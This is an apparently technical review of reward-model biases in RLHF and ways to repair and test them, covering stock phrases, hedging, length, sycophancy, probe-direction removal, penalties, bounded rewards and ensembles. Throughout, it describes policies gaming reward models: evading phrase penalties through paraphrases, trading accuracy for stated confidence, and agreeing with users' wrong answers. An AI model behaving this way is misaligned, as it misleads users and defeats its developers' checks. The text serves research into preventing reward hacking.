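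The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that surface features matter less in mathematics and coding. They also trained policies by DPO on answers labelled by each reward model. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model, 48.3% with ODIN and 52.5% with their method. Leaving out the ties lowered their method's win rate only to 51.7%. The experiment with the planted phrase had no version without the ties, so it doesn't show how much they contributed to that result.

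*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found this kind of pairing effective. Its own method supplements the training data with adversarial answers that expose a reward model's mistakes.

### Changing one real quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method called Crome. It combines pairs of answers that differ in one real quality with pairs labelled as ties because the prompt is unrelated to both answers. Crome never edits surface features directly, so developers don't have to list them.

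1. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for the question, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It improves a weak answer in one of these qualities, or makes a strong answer worse in one. The better version is the winner.
3. Original and newly written pairs are matched with unrelated questions and labelled as ties.
4. The researchers keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on them together with the original data.

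With Gemma 2 9B as the starting model, reward models that read both answers together had an average RewardBench accuracy of 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome. Most of Crome's gain over RRM came from safety and reasoning questions. For models that score each answer separately, Crome's lead over RRM was smaller, at 85.5% to 83.5%, and Crome did worse than RRM on the difficult chat questions.

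Srivastava and colleagues also used reWordBench, which alters answers without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of the 23 alterations, but these changes still lowered its accuracy by about 20% relative to RewardBench, compared with about 22% for RRM.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried other kinds of ties. One pairs the chosen answer with a version of the rejected answer that has been rewritten to match the chosen answer's content but keep its own style. This kind did best on reWordBench, while the ties under unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Matching the content seems well suited to stock phrases, because if the chosen answer ends with "Hope this helps!" and the rewritten one doesn't, the tie trains the reward model to ignore the phrase in an answer that fits the question. Srivastava and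 colleagues caution that the rewritten content doesn't match perfectly, and they did not test a stock phrase.

Crome also depends on the language model that writes the new answers. If that model opens its improved versions with "Certainly!", the preferred answer in each of those pairs will contain the phrase. The ties in step 3 counteract this, because they include the newly written answers, but a developer can also search for the phrase and remove it before training. The developer also needs to check the list of qualities in step 1, because if it includes friendliness, the language model may improve an answer by adding "Hope this helps!".

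## Correcting a trained reward model and limiting its effect on the policy

Retraining a reward model requires the original preference data and a lot of compute, and a developer who has downloaded someone else's model may have neither. That developer can still edit the trained network so that it stops responding to a phrase, or limit how much its scores change the policy. An edit can target a single phrase or style, whereas most limits on the policy restrict good changes along with bad ones.

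### A phrase that costs right answers their lead

*One Bias After Another* tests an edit of this kind on a fixed phrase. The researchers used questions from four benchmarks to measure how often each of five reward models scored a right answer above a wrong one. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the right answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The paper's text gives this as "22.6%", but the results for the individual models, which average 22.6, are in percentage points.

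| Reward model | Accuracy lost to the phrase | Lost after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (older) | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Allen Institute for AI, 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork, built on Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

A negative figure means the right answer did slightly better with the phrase than without it. The last model in the table is the one Wang and colleagues audited. On school mathematics questions, it scored a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time, and a hedged wrong answer above the same answer without the hedge only 0.7% of the time. Training against this model would therefore reward a policy for sounding certain.

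This phrase earns a penalty, while "Hope this helps!" earns a bonus, but the same correction can remove either.

### Finding a direction and removing it

At its last layer, a reward model represents the end of an answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged h over answers with the phrase, averaged it again over the same answers without the phrase, and subtracted:

p = (average h with the phrase − average h without it) / length of that difference

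Dividing by the length makes p one unit long. The result is a probe direction, a direction in the network's internal activity that tracks one feature. The correction subtracts from each h the part that lies along p:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

The product p·h measures how far h extends along p, and α sets how much of that component to remove. Setting α to 1 removes all of it, which is called projection.

Suppose h has two numbers and the score is the first. Right answers have an average h of (2.0, 1.0) without the phrase and (1.4, 1.8) with it. The difference is (−0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1, so it is p.

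| Answer | h | Score | p·h | h′ | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, plain | (2.0, 1.0) | 2.00 | −0.4 | (1.76, 1.32) | 1.76 |
| Right, hedged | (1.4, 1.8) | 1.40 | 0.6 | (1.76, 1.32) | 1.76 |
| Wrong, plain | (1.7, 0.9) | 1.70 | −0.3 | (1.52, 1.14) | 1.52 |

Before the correction, the wrong answer scores 0.30 higher than the hedged right answer. Afterwards, the right answer scores 0.24 higher than the wrong one, with or without the hedge. The plain right answer's lead was 0.30 before the correction, and it shrank because part of the difference between the two answers also lay along p. In real reward models, h has thousands of numbers, so removing one direction usually loses less of the useful difference between answers.

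When the score is a weighted sum w·h, a developer can make the correction permanently by replacing the weights w with w − α(w·p)p. The corrected model then takes no more computation to run than the original.

Full removal brings the average effect of any phrase to exactly zero on the examples used to compute p, because the average difference between the two groups lies entirely along p. Therefore, only new examples can show that the correction works. The researchers computed their directions from 500 to 1,172 questions per benchmark and tested them on a total of over 27,000 other questions.

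Removing a phrase's effect entirely may also be a mistake, because human votes may justify part of it. An α below 1 leaves a share 1 − α of the phrase's average effect in place on the examples used to compute p. If a reward model adds 0.92 for a phrase and human votes justify only 0.20, setting α to 0.78 reduces the bonus to about the right size. An α above 1 turns a bonus into a penalty.

### What remained after the correction

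Hedging is more useful on a wrong answer than on a right one, so a good correction shouldn't remove its effect on the score in every case. Researchers separated the questions that each reward model had ranked correctly without hedging from those it had ranked incorrectly. On the first group, every corrected model still scored the plain right answer above the hedged one on every benchmark. On the second, the hedged version scored higher more than half the time in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The corrected scores therefore still partly reflected which questions the reward model could judge correctly.

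The direction also responded to more than one exact phrase. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each answer expressed, on a scale from 1 to 10, in 257 RewardBench 2 cases where the correction changed which answer a reward model preferred. It was not told which answer was which. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40. The difference is modest, but it suggests that a correction built from the original wording would probably also affect a near-synonym such as "I could be mistaken".

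A related experiment shows that removal can go too far. The researchers added a line giving the answerer's confidence as low, medium or high, and recorded which level each reward model scored highest. They measured the correlation between that level and whether the reward model had picked the right answer. For the Skywork model built on Qwen 8B, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the Skywork model built on Llama, full removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half removal left it unchanged. The Llama-based model's preference for confident labels evidently carried some useful information, which was lost with full removal.

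A less visible drawback is that removing a direction can change the scale of the rewards. In one of the Skywork models, removing the hedging direction cut the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 to 5.2, although accuracy hardly changed. Dividing every reward by four has the same effect on the policy as multiplying the KL weight by four. If a developer keeps the old weight, a stock phrase might become rarer only because training now changes the policy less overall.

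The experiments didn't include friendly closings or self-descriptions. To try the method on "Hope this helps!", a developer could build p from several friendly closings, each paired with a neutral closing of the same length, so that the direction captures friendliness rather than length. The method needs access to the network's internal activity and a few hundred pairs, but no new human labels.

### Length, in old and new reward models

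The researchers used mathematics problems to study length, because a solution can grow longer without becoming wrong. Each problem had a wrong solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words and a wordier version of the correct one of about 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Short right answer: before, after | Long right answer: before, after |
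|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (older) | 49.5%, 45.8% | 83.7%, 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3%, 78.9% | 67.5%, 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9%, 84.5% | 71.0%, 81.4% |
| Allen Institute, 8B | 81.2%, 81.9% | 56.2%, 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2%, 75.3% | 67.7%, 69.8% |

OpenAssistant's model scored long right answers well only because they were long. Once the researchers removed the length direction, it did no better than guessing. The four newer models instead penalised right answers for being wordy, after their developers had curated the training data to discourage padding. The correction reduced this penalty in all four, though the improvement was not statistically significant for the Skywork model built on Llama.

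After the correction, the correlation between reward and length across all the answers in RewardBench 2 fell from 0.611 to 0.067 in the OpenAssistant model. In the newer models it started at 0.27 to 0.47 and rose slightly. This can be consistent with the finding that the newer models penalise wordiness, because the correlation mixes answers to different prompts, and longer answers may be better, whereas the mathematics test holds correctness fixed.

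The distinction between correlation within a prompt and correlation across prompts matters for best-of-n sampling, which only compares answers to the same prompt. With 64 answers to each of 512 prompts, projection reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. Another method, which fits a curve of reward against length over all the answers and subtracts it, cut the correlation across prompts from 0.316 to 0.037 but left the correlation within prompts at 0.116. *ODIN* has a similar weakness. Judges also compared the answers selected using projection with those selected by the uncorrected reward models. After adjusting for length, the answers selected using projection won more than half the time for four of the five models, but only 46.2% of the time for the Allen Institute's model.

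Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Removing the hedging and answer-order directions as well left it at 69.3%. The researchers describe the corrected models as no worse than the originals, but their test allows for a drop of up to 5 points. The Allen Institute's model lost 1.9 points, which a developer choosing between leading models might well notice.

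Answer order was the other bias that the correction partly reduced. Every model's accuracy depended on the position of the right option in a multiple-choice list. On the mathematics questions, the standard deviation of the OpenAssistant model's accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but several of the newer models hardly changed.

### Agreeing with the user

This treatment did not correct some preferences. The researchers took questions that the reward models got right without any addition, then added "I think the answer is…" and a wrong answer to the user's question. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

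Removing a direction for agreement from the Skywork model built on Llama lowered both harmful and helpful agreement on one benchmark. The model went along with wrong suggestions less often, with the rate falling from 30.5% to 17.7%. But on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, the rate at which a correct suggestion led it to the right answer also fell, from 35.9% to 16.0%. The same change had a worse effect on the Allen Institute's model in mathematics, where harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

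The researchers' explanation is that the reward model's internal activity is much the same whether an answer agrees with a right suggestion or a wrong one. To test this, they trained simple classifiers on that activity. A score of 0.5 means a classifier is guessing, and 1.0 means it separates the groups perfectly. Classifiers separating hedged from plain answers scored 0.81 to 1.00, which fell to between 0.52 and 0.56 once the researchers removed a single direction. Classifiers separating right from wrong agreement scored only 0.49 to 0.77 even before the removal.

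Removing the direction that represents "As an AI language model" from a reward model could remove the reward for the phrase even where it is a useful disclosure. This happens if the model represents the phrase identically before a recipe, where it is boilerplate, and before a medical answer, where it is useful. A developer can check for this in advance by training a classifier on the model's representations to tell useful disclosures from boilerplate. If the classifier does little better than guessing, the developer has to correct the reward model with training data that separates the two.

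### Familiar writing styles

A stock phrase may also earn reward as part of a whole model's way of writing. *One Bias After Another* measures this by asking how natural an answer looks to one language model compared with others:

s = log-probability the language model gives the answer / length of the answer in bytes

Δ = s − median of s over the other language models

A positive Δ means that the answer is more typical of this model's style than of the rest. The researchers computed Δ for ten language models on 4,800 answers written by 24 models, and correlated it with the scores of the five reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size for each reward model, but each reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 in size, positive or negative, with the Δ of at least one language model. Squaring these figures suggests that style accounts for about 1% of the variation in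 reward ranks on average, and 4% to 16% in the most extreme cases.

All five reward models, including those built on other model families, gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They may all favour its style, but because the measure does not hold quality fixed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may instead assign higher probability to good answers than the other models do. The researchers class style as too entangled to remove with a single direction. The classifier results are less decisive, because the scores started at only 0.66 to 0.85 and removing one direction lowered them to between 0.53 and 0.62.

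If the effect is real, a phrase typical of one model family could gain or lose reward even if no rater had an opinion about it. Banning the phrase would leave the family's other traits in place.

### When pressure moves to another habit

Correcting one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model against the Skywork reward model built on Llama, with a penalty for length:

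reward used in training = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They ran four training runs at each of three penalty strengths. Average answer length fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest, λ = 8, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes.

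A likely reason is that hedges add length. At the strongest setting, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8, on top of whatever the reward model already deducts for sounding unsure. The policy could both shorten its answers and get a higher score from the reward model by leaving out its doubts. It could also leave out useful statements about itself, such as "I can't see the photograph", because they add length too.

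### Penalising a listed phrase

The most direct way to limit the phrase is to search each answer for it during training and subtract a fixed penalty c from the reward if it appears. The length experiment is the nearest evidence on how this would work, but the formula for the optimal policy predicts that if the phrase earns a bonus b, training will multiply its odds by exp((b − c)/β), where β is the KL weight. A penalty equal to the bonus would leave the phrase at its starting frequency. With a bonus of 0.40, a penalty of 1 and a KL weight of 0.1, a phrase that began in 1% of answers would end up in about 1 in 40,000.

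The search takes almost no compute, but the policy can switch to paraphrases that the search misses. In the earlier example, the reward model favours friendly closings in general, adding 0.40 for "Hope this helps!" and 0.35 for a paraphrase. Suppose that every such closing appears in 1% of answers before training. The table shows the share of answers that end with any friendly closing after training at a KL weight of 0.1.

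| Paraphrases available | No penalty | "Hope this helps!" heavily penalised |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | 25% |
| Ten | 81% | 79% |

If the policy has one paraphrase of the listed phrase available, the penalty nearly halves the share of responses that end with a friendly closing, although use of the paraphrase rises from 18% to 25%. If it has ten, about four in five responses end with a friendly closing, with or without the penalty. Yet counting only the listed phrase would make the penalty look completely successful.

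A classifier or language model that recognises friendly closings would also catch the paraphrases, but it needs more compute and gives the policy a second scorer to exploit. A flat penalty on self-descriptions would also suppress the ones that users need, so the developer should apply it only to kinds of prompt where people prefer the answer without the self-description. Setting the penalty c to the measured excess bonus, rather than a large round number, reduces the harm when the search flags a legitimate use.

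### Bounding the reward

Other limits need no list. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that the reward used in training should have a ceiling, and should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their version is

reward used in training = σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reward model's score for an answer from the starting model. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the predicted probability that the policy's answer beats the starting model's, so it can never exceed 1.

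A stock phrase with a bonus of 0.405 adds less to the training reward when the answer already scores well. If the answer scores the same as the starting model's answer, adding the phrase raises the training reward from 0.50 to 0.60, a gain of 0.10. If the answer already scores 3 higher, the phrase raises the reward from 0.953 to 0.968, a gain of only 0.015.

Whether that gain is small enough depends on the KL weight. Fu and colleagues used a weight of 0.005, and at that weight even a gain of 0.015 multiplies the odds of the phrase by about 21. Among answers with that lead, a phrase would go from 1% to about 18%. The ceiling applies equally to every wording, so near-synonyms get no special advantage, but it also limits the reward for real improvements.

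In the main experiment, the researchers trained a policy built on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare its answers with those of the starting model. With the ordinary reward, the reward model's score kept rising while the policy got much worse, and by the end the policy's length-adjusted win rate was 0.1%. With the bounded reward, the win rate was 70.8%. A policy trained on ODIN's quality output also got much worse, and its win rate fell to 0.0%.

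These differences are large, but they concern a total breakdown of training, not the spread of a phrase. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the critic, an auxiliary network that predicts future reward during training and handles very large values poorly. The benefit was smaller with an algorithm that doesn't use a critic, and less evident on a Qwen model that didn't collapse in the first place. They also acknowledge that bounding does little to improve the best version saved during training. Instead, it keeps the policy near that quality for longer.

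### A stronger KL penalty, or an earlier stop

Raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 in the same setting lowered the reward model's score and improved the win rate. A higher weight also makes stock phrases rarer, as the earlier table showed, but it limits useful changes too. Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers include a worked example, and raters choose those answers 75% of the time. The optimal policy then includes an example almost always at a weight of 0.1, but only half the time at 0.5.

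*Helping or Herding?* objects that a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model without correcting any error in the reward model. The penalty also restrains the policy where the reward model is right and a developer wants the policy to move away from the starting model.

Stopping early has much the same drawback, since it gives up whatever the policy would have learned later. It also requires knowing when to stop. Fu and colleagues found that, with a bounded reward, the training reward levelled off while the win rate was still high, so they could use the plateau as a signal to stop without any outside evaluation. The ordinary reward left little time to react. A policy built on a larger Gemma model began to go wrong after about 1,500 training steps, and its win rate fell to zero soon after step 2,600.

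The developer can't tell from a plateau in the reward that a stock phrase is spreading, so they also have to count phrases in each saved version of the policy. Counting all friendly closings, not just one exact string, shows whether near-synonyms are spreading too.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, in the hope that the models' errors differ. *Helping or Herding?* tested this with five language models that Google researchers had pretrained identically except for the random seed, which determined the network's initial values and the sample of text it read. The researchers trained five reward models from each, again varying only the seed, which gave them 25 for each task and network size.

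All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. Their scores agreed much less on the answers that best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning produced, especially when the reward models came from different pretrained models. The researchers combined five reward models at a time, using the mean score, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises answers whose scores vary between models. Each reward model can add its own constant to every score for a prompt, so the researchers first changed the training loss to pull the scores towards zero and make them comparable.

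The next table applies these rules to a stock phrase, for an answer that all five models otherwise score alike.

| Bonus for the phrase in each model | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Every rule reduces or removes the bonus if only one of the five models has learned to favour the phrase by chance, but no rule helps if all five have learned to favour it.

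Ensembles improved results on average. In best-of-n selection of summaries, the largest single reward models had a win rate of 85.3% over the starting model. Ensembles of five reached 87.3% when the reward models shared a pretrained model and 90% when each was pretrained separately. But pretraining five language models costs far more than most developers can afford, and running several large reward models is slow even when they already exist.

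*UMM-RM* (2025) lists several ways to build an ensemble with fewer computing resources, including sharing one network among several output layers, using sets of small add-on adapters, and averaging the weights of several reward models into one. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, averaging five reward models gave a win rate of 60.7%, far better than the collapse with a single model but below the 70.8% from the bounded reward. Developers usually start all the members of an ensemble from the same pretrained model, so the members may share its biases.

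Separate pretraining did not remove every shared bias. An assistant trained for helpfulness against an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models came to use lists in about 50% of its answers. In the preference data, lists had appeared in roughly 8% of both chosen and rejected answers, so counting them would not have revealed that the reward models would all favour lists. Other policies doubled the length of their summaries, or left out numbers when the reward was for factual accuracy.

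A formulaic layout is similar to a formulaic phrase. If all the reward models in an ensemble favour friendly closings, the ensemble will reward a near-synonym of a stock closing as readily as the original.

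## Checking that the repair worked

A repair can appear to work on the examples the developer used to make it and still leave the policy repeating the phrase. It can also remove the phrase but damage something else. Four checks, listed in order of effort, catch most of these failures.

| Check | What to measure | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase test on new prompts | Bonus for the phrase and its paraphrases | A bonus clearly above or below what human votes justify |
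| Ranking accuracy | Share of right answers that score highest | A fall larger than a margin fixed in advance |
| Best-of-n | How often selected answers contain the phrase, and how good they are | Selected answers use the phrase clearly more often than the samples do, or are worse than before |
| Policy training | Rates of the phrase, related phrases and other habits, plus quality | The phrase is still too common, another habit has grown, or quality has fallen |

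A developer who finds a failure early can change the repair before paying for a training run.

### Repeating the phrase test

The second test needs prompts that were not used in the repair. Removing a probe direction, for example, always brings the average bonus on the original examples to zero. The new counterfactual pairs should include the exact phrase, several paraphrases and a neutral sentence for comparison.

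Suppose "Hope this helps!" earned 0.40 before the repair, its paraphrases earned 0.35, and human voters are indifferent to all of them. With a margin of error of 0.05, the new results might look like this:

| Exact phrase | Paraphrases | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.04 | Pass |
| 0.02 | 0.33 | Fail: the repair removed only the exact string |
| −0.35 | −0.30 | Fail: the bonus has become a penalty |

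The last result is overcorrection, which Bharadwaj and colleagues saw for two features after adding counterfactual pairs. As in the first test, the developer should report the results for each kind of prompt separately.

### Ranking accuracy

A reward model that gave every answer the same score would pass the phrase test, so the developer also has to check that the repaired model still scores good answers above bad ones. *One Bias After Another* allowed a drop of up to 5 points on RewardBench 2. The top five models on the leaderboard span the same range, so a reward model could pass and still fall from first place to fifth.

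A tighter margin is practical because the original and repaired models can score the same answers. Suppose the repair changes whether the model is right on 4% of 1,865 prompts, with about as many gains as losses. The margin of error for the difference in accuracy is then about 0.9 points, small enough to rule out a fall of 1 point or more.

A small fall in accuracy after the repair may be harmless, because some of the original accuracy may have come from a shortcut. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. It was less accurate than a model with standard training on chat questions from the original RewardBench (90.5% against 93.6%), but more accurate when the researchers altered the wording or format of those questions and answers (82.6% against 78.3%). A language model acting as judge also preferred answers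 produced with the help of the paraphrase-trained model to those produced with the standard one, in up to 59% of comparisons.

### What the benchmarks measure

reWordBench consists of 28 such alterations, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra spaces around punctuation. All ten reward models in the study lost accuracy. Seven of them output a score directly, and the most accurate of those seven lost its lead after 18 of the 28 alterations.

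One of reWordBench's alterations comes close to testing for a stock phrase. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, every right answer puts its result in a box, and every wrong answer puts it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%. But most of the other alterations change both answers in the same way, so any bonus a phrase adds to both scores cancels out. A good result on reWordBench is therefore only weak evidence that a reward model doesn't favour a particular phrase.

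*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models can detect a small error when the style favours the wrong answer. For most questions, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer, so a reward model couldn't pick the right one by recognising a stronger model's writing. Each answer came in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the "hard" comparisons, and the right answer has it in the "easy" ones.

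In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy that wrongly said "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66. The best model overall, an early Skywork model, was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of those with matching styles and 46.6% of hard ones. Another model, SOLAR, did better on hard comparisons (69.4%) than on easy ones (57.5%), so it seems to have favoured plainer answers, much as some newer reward models penalise wordiness. A developer should therefore check both easy and hard accuracy after a repair, because if hard accuracy rises while easy accuracy collapses, the bias has only changed direction.

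Those scores are from 2024. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used RM-Bench to test how well a newer series resists style biases. The benchmark covers only length and Markdown, so even a perfect score wouldn't rule out a bonus for a phrase. The model that gave "Hope this helps!" an average bonus of 0.92 belongs to this newer series and also led RewardBench 2.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas, most of them taken from previously unreleased real conversations. A typical question has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The best model in the paper scored 84.1% overall.

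The part of RewardBench 2 most relevant to stock phrases is a set of 102 questions that each have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the spread of its scores for the right ones. An answer with "Hope this helps!" and the same answer without it are also about equally good, so a developer could add such pairs and score them in the same way.

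Overall accuracy is too imprecise to show whether a reward model favours a rare phrase, or whether a repair has worked. If the phrase appears in 1% of answers, about 73 of the 1,865 prompts will have it in at least one of their four answers. If the bonus for the phrase produces the wrong winner in a tenth of those, accuracy falls by about 0.4 points, which is well within the margin of error of about 1.7 points for a score near 84%.

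### How well the scores predict results

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-n sampling. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and each reward model selected one. The average quality of the selected answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. This correlation is strong, but a high correlation is easier to obtain when the reward models range from poor to excellent, as these did. It is weaker evidence about two versions of one reward model whose scores differ by a point.

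The scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced weaker policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones, roughly matching the 60.3 of a comparable model trained by DPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results because they came from a different line of models than the policy did. Results also suffered when the reward model was trained on prompts unlike those used to train the policy. The researchers advise applying a leading reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of downloading the leading model.

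RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with policy results (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench (p = 0.51). These p-values are consistent with a sample of only twelve points, probably four reward models on three kinds of task, so RM-Bench's advantage could be due to chance.

More recent results give little reason to rely on benchmark accuracy alone. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that RewardBench 2 accuracy was negatively correlated with the improvement from policy training, and that accuracy on prompts from the training set was a better guide. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had reported a negative correlation for the leading models on the original RewardBench. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons. The accuracy of the models' choices correlated with policy results at only 0.22 to 0.38 on three benchmarks,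 while a measure that also took the reasons into account had a correlation of 0.947 on one of them.

A developer should use a benchmark to check the repaired reward model for general damage. For a more informative test of accuracy, the developer should use prompts like those the policy will train on.

### Best-of-n, then a training run

For the best-of-n check, the developer samples answers from the starting policy once, and the original and repaired reward models each select one answer per prompt from the same set. Suppose there are 16 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and 160 of the 16,000 answers contain the phrase. A reward model that ignores the phrase should select about 10 of those 160. Chance could easily produce 13 selections, but not 30. Answers with the phrase may be better in other ways, so the developer should also delete the phrase from the selected answers and check whether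 they are still selected.

The quality of the selected answers matters too. When *One Bias After Another* removed the length direction, average best-of-64 accuracy on school mathematics questions rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The fitted-curve correction for length was less reliable. When Lamparth and colleagues retested it, best-of-n accuracy on the mathematics questions fell by 3.6 points for one of the five reward models.

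The developer can also use the same samples to make a rough forecast of policy training by weighting each answer by exp(r/β), as in the formula for the optimal policy. The forecast becomes unreliable when the KL weight β is small. When β is 0.1, an answer that scores 1 point higher than another counts about 22,000 times as much, so one sample can decide the result for a whole prompt.

In the final check, the developer trains two policies from the same starting model with the same prompts and settings, one against the original reward model and one against the repaired one. Without the policy trained against the original, the developer can't tell whether the repair or some other change made the phrase rarer. The two reward models' scores should also have a similar spread, which the ranking test doesn't measure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the check with a starting policy from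 a different model family.

### When one shortcut replaces another

A policy that can no longer earn reward from one habit may turn to another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their length-penalty experiment, the policy became more confident and less accurate. Its stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, with a score that fell from 0.72 to 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

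Not every related habit changed. In the training experiment, the length penalty didn't make the policy more likely to give in to the user, although a separate study of 14,375 answers by eight language models suggested that it might. In that study, when Reddit users had judged a person to be in the wrong, replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the other replies. A correlation between two habits can suggest which substitutions to check for, but doesn't establish that they will happen.

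The researchers also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a good repair from a harmful one. Suppose every answer has a length, a level of confidence and a true quality, each measured in standard deviations. The reward model adds the three together, and the repair removes length from the sum. In the test answers the three are unrelated, but in the starting policy's answers length may be correlated with the other two. With a KL weight of 1, the repair then changes the trained policy's average confidence and quality by the correlation of each with length, with the sign reversed:

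| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better quality, but more confidence |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Only the starting policy differs between the table's four rows. The reward model, the repair and the test answers are the same, so any benchmark gives the same score in each case, even if it measures true quality perfectly. The table reverses the sign that the paper uses for confidence, so that confidence rises as it did in the experiment. In the paper's version confidence falls, and the researchers still count that as substitution because their definition covers any change in another surface feature. That definition seems too broad,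 since a developer would usually welcome a fall in a second bad habit.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none with enough evidence to show a successful repair by their standard. Quality fell in at least one setting in five of them, including *One Bias After Another*, which shares three authors with the review. Another twelve reported that the policy had improved but didn't track enough other habits to rule out substitution, and the remaining 13 didn't measure the policy's true quality. The standard is demanding, but part of it takes little extra work to meet, because a developer who has already trained a policy can measure length, confidence and agreement with the user in the same answers.

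The direct evidence for substitution comes from one small policy, one reward model and a penalty on length rather than on a stock phrase. For a repair aimed at "Hope this helps!", it would be sensible to track other friendly closings, flattering openers, exclamation marks and offers of further help, along with answer length and factual accuracy. A clean result would not rule out changes in habits that weren't tracked.

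### How many answers to count

Suppose the phrase appears in 0.5% of the original policy's answers and the repair halves that to 0.25%. The number of answers needed from each policy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With p₁ = 0.005 and p₂ = 0.0025, n is about 9,400. The developer would then expect to find the phrase 47 times in the original policy's answers and about 24 times in the repaired policy's.

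| Rate before | Rate after | Answers needed from each policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 900 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 9,400 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

With only 1,000 answers from each policy, the chance of detecting a fall from 0.5% to 0.25% in the share of answers containing the phrase is about 15%. Someone who reads 200 answers from the unrepaired policy has a 37% chance of never seeing the phrase, and could easily conclude that there was no fault to repair.

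Testing the kinds of prompts that tend to produce the phrase can save much of this work. If the phrase appears in 5% of answers to political questions and nowhere else, and those questions make up a tenth of the traffic, the overall rate is 0.5%. Testing only political questions would take 900 answers from each policy instead of 9,400. The developer still needs a smaller general sample to check whether the phrase now appears in answers on other topics.

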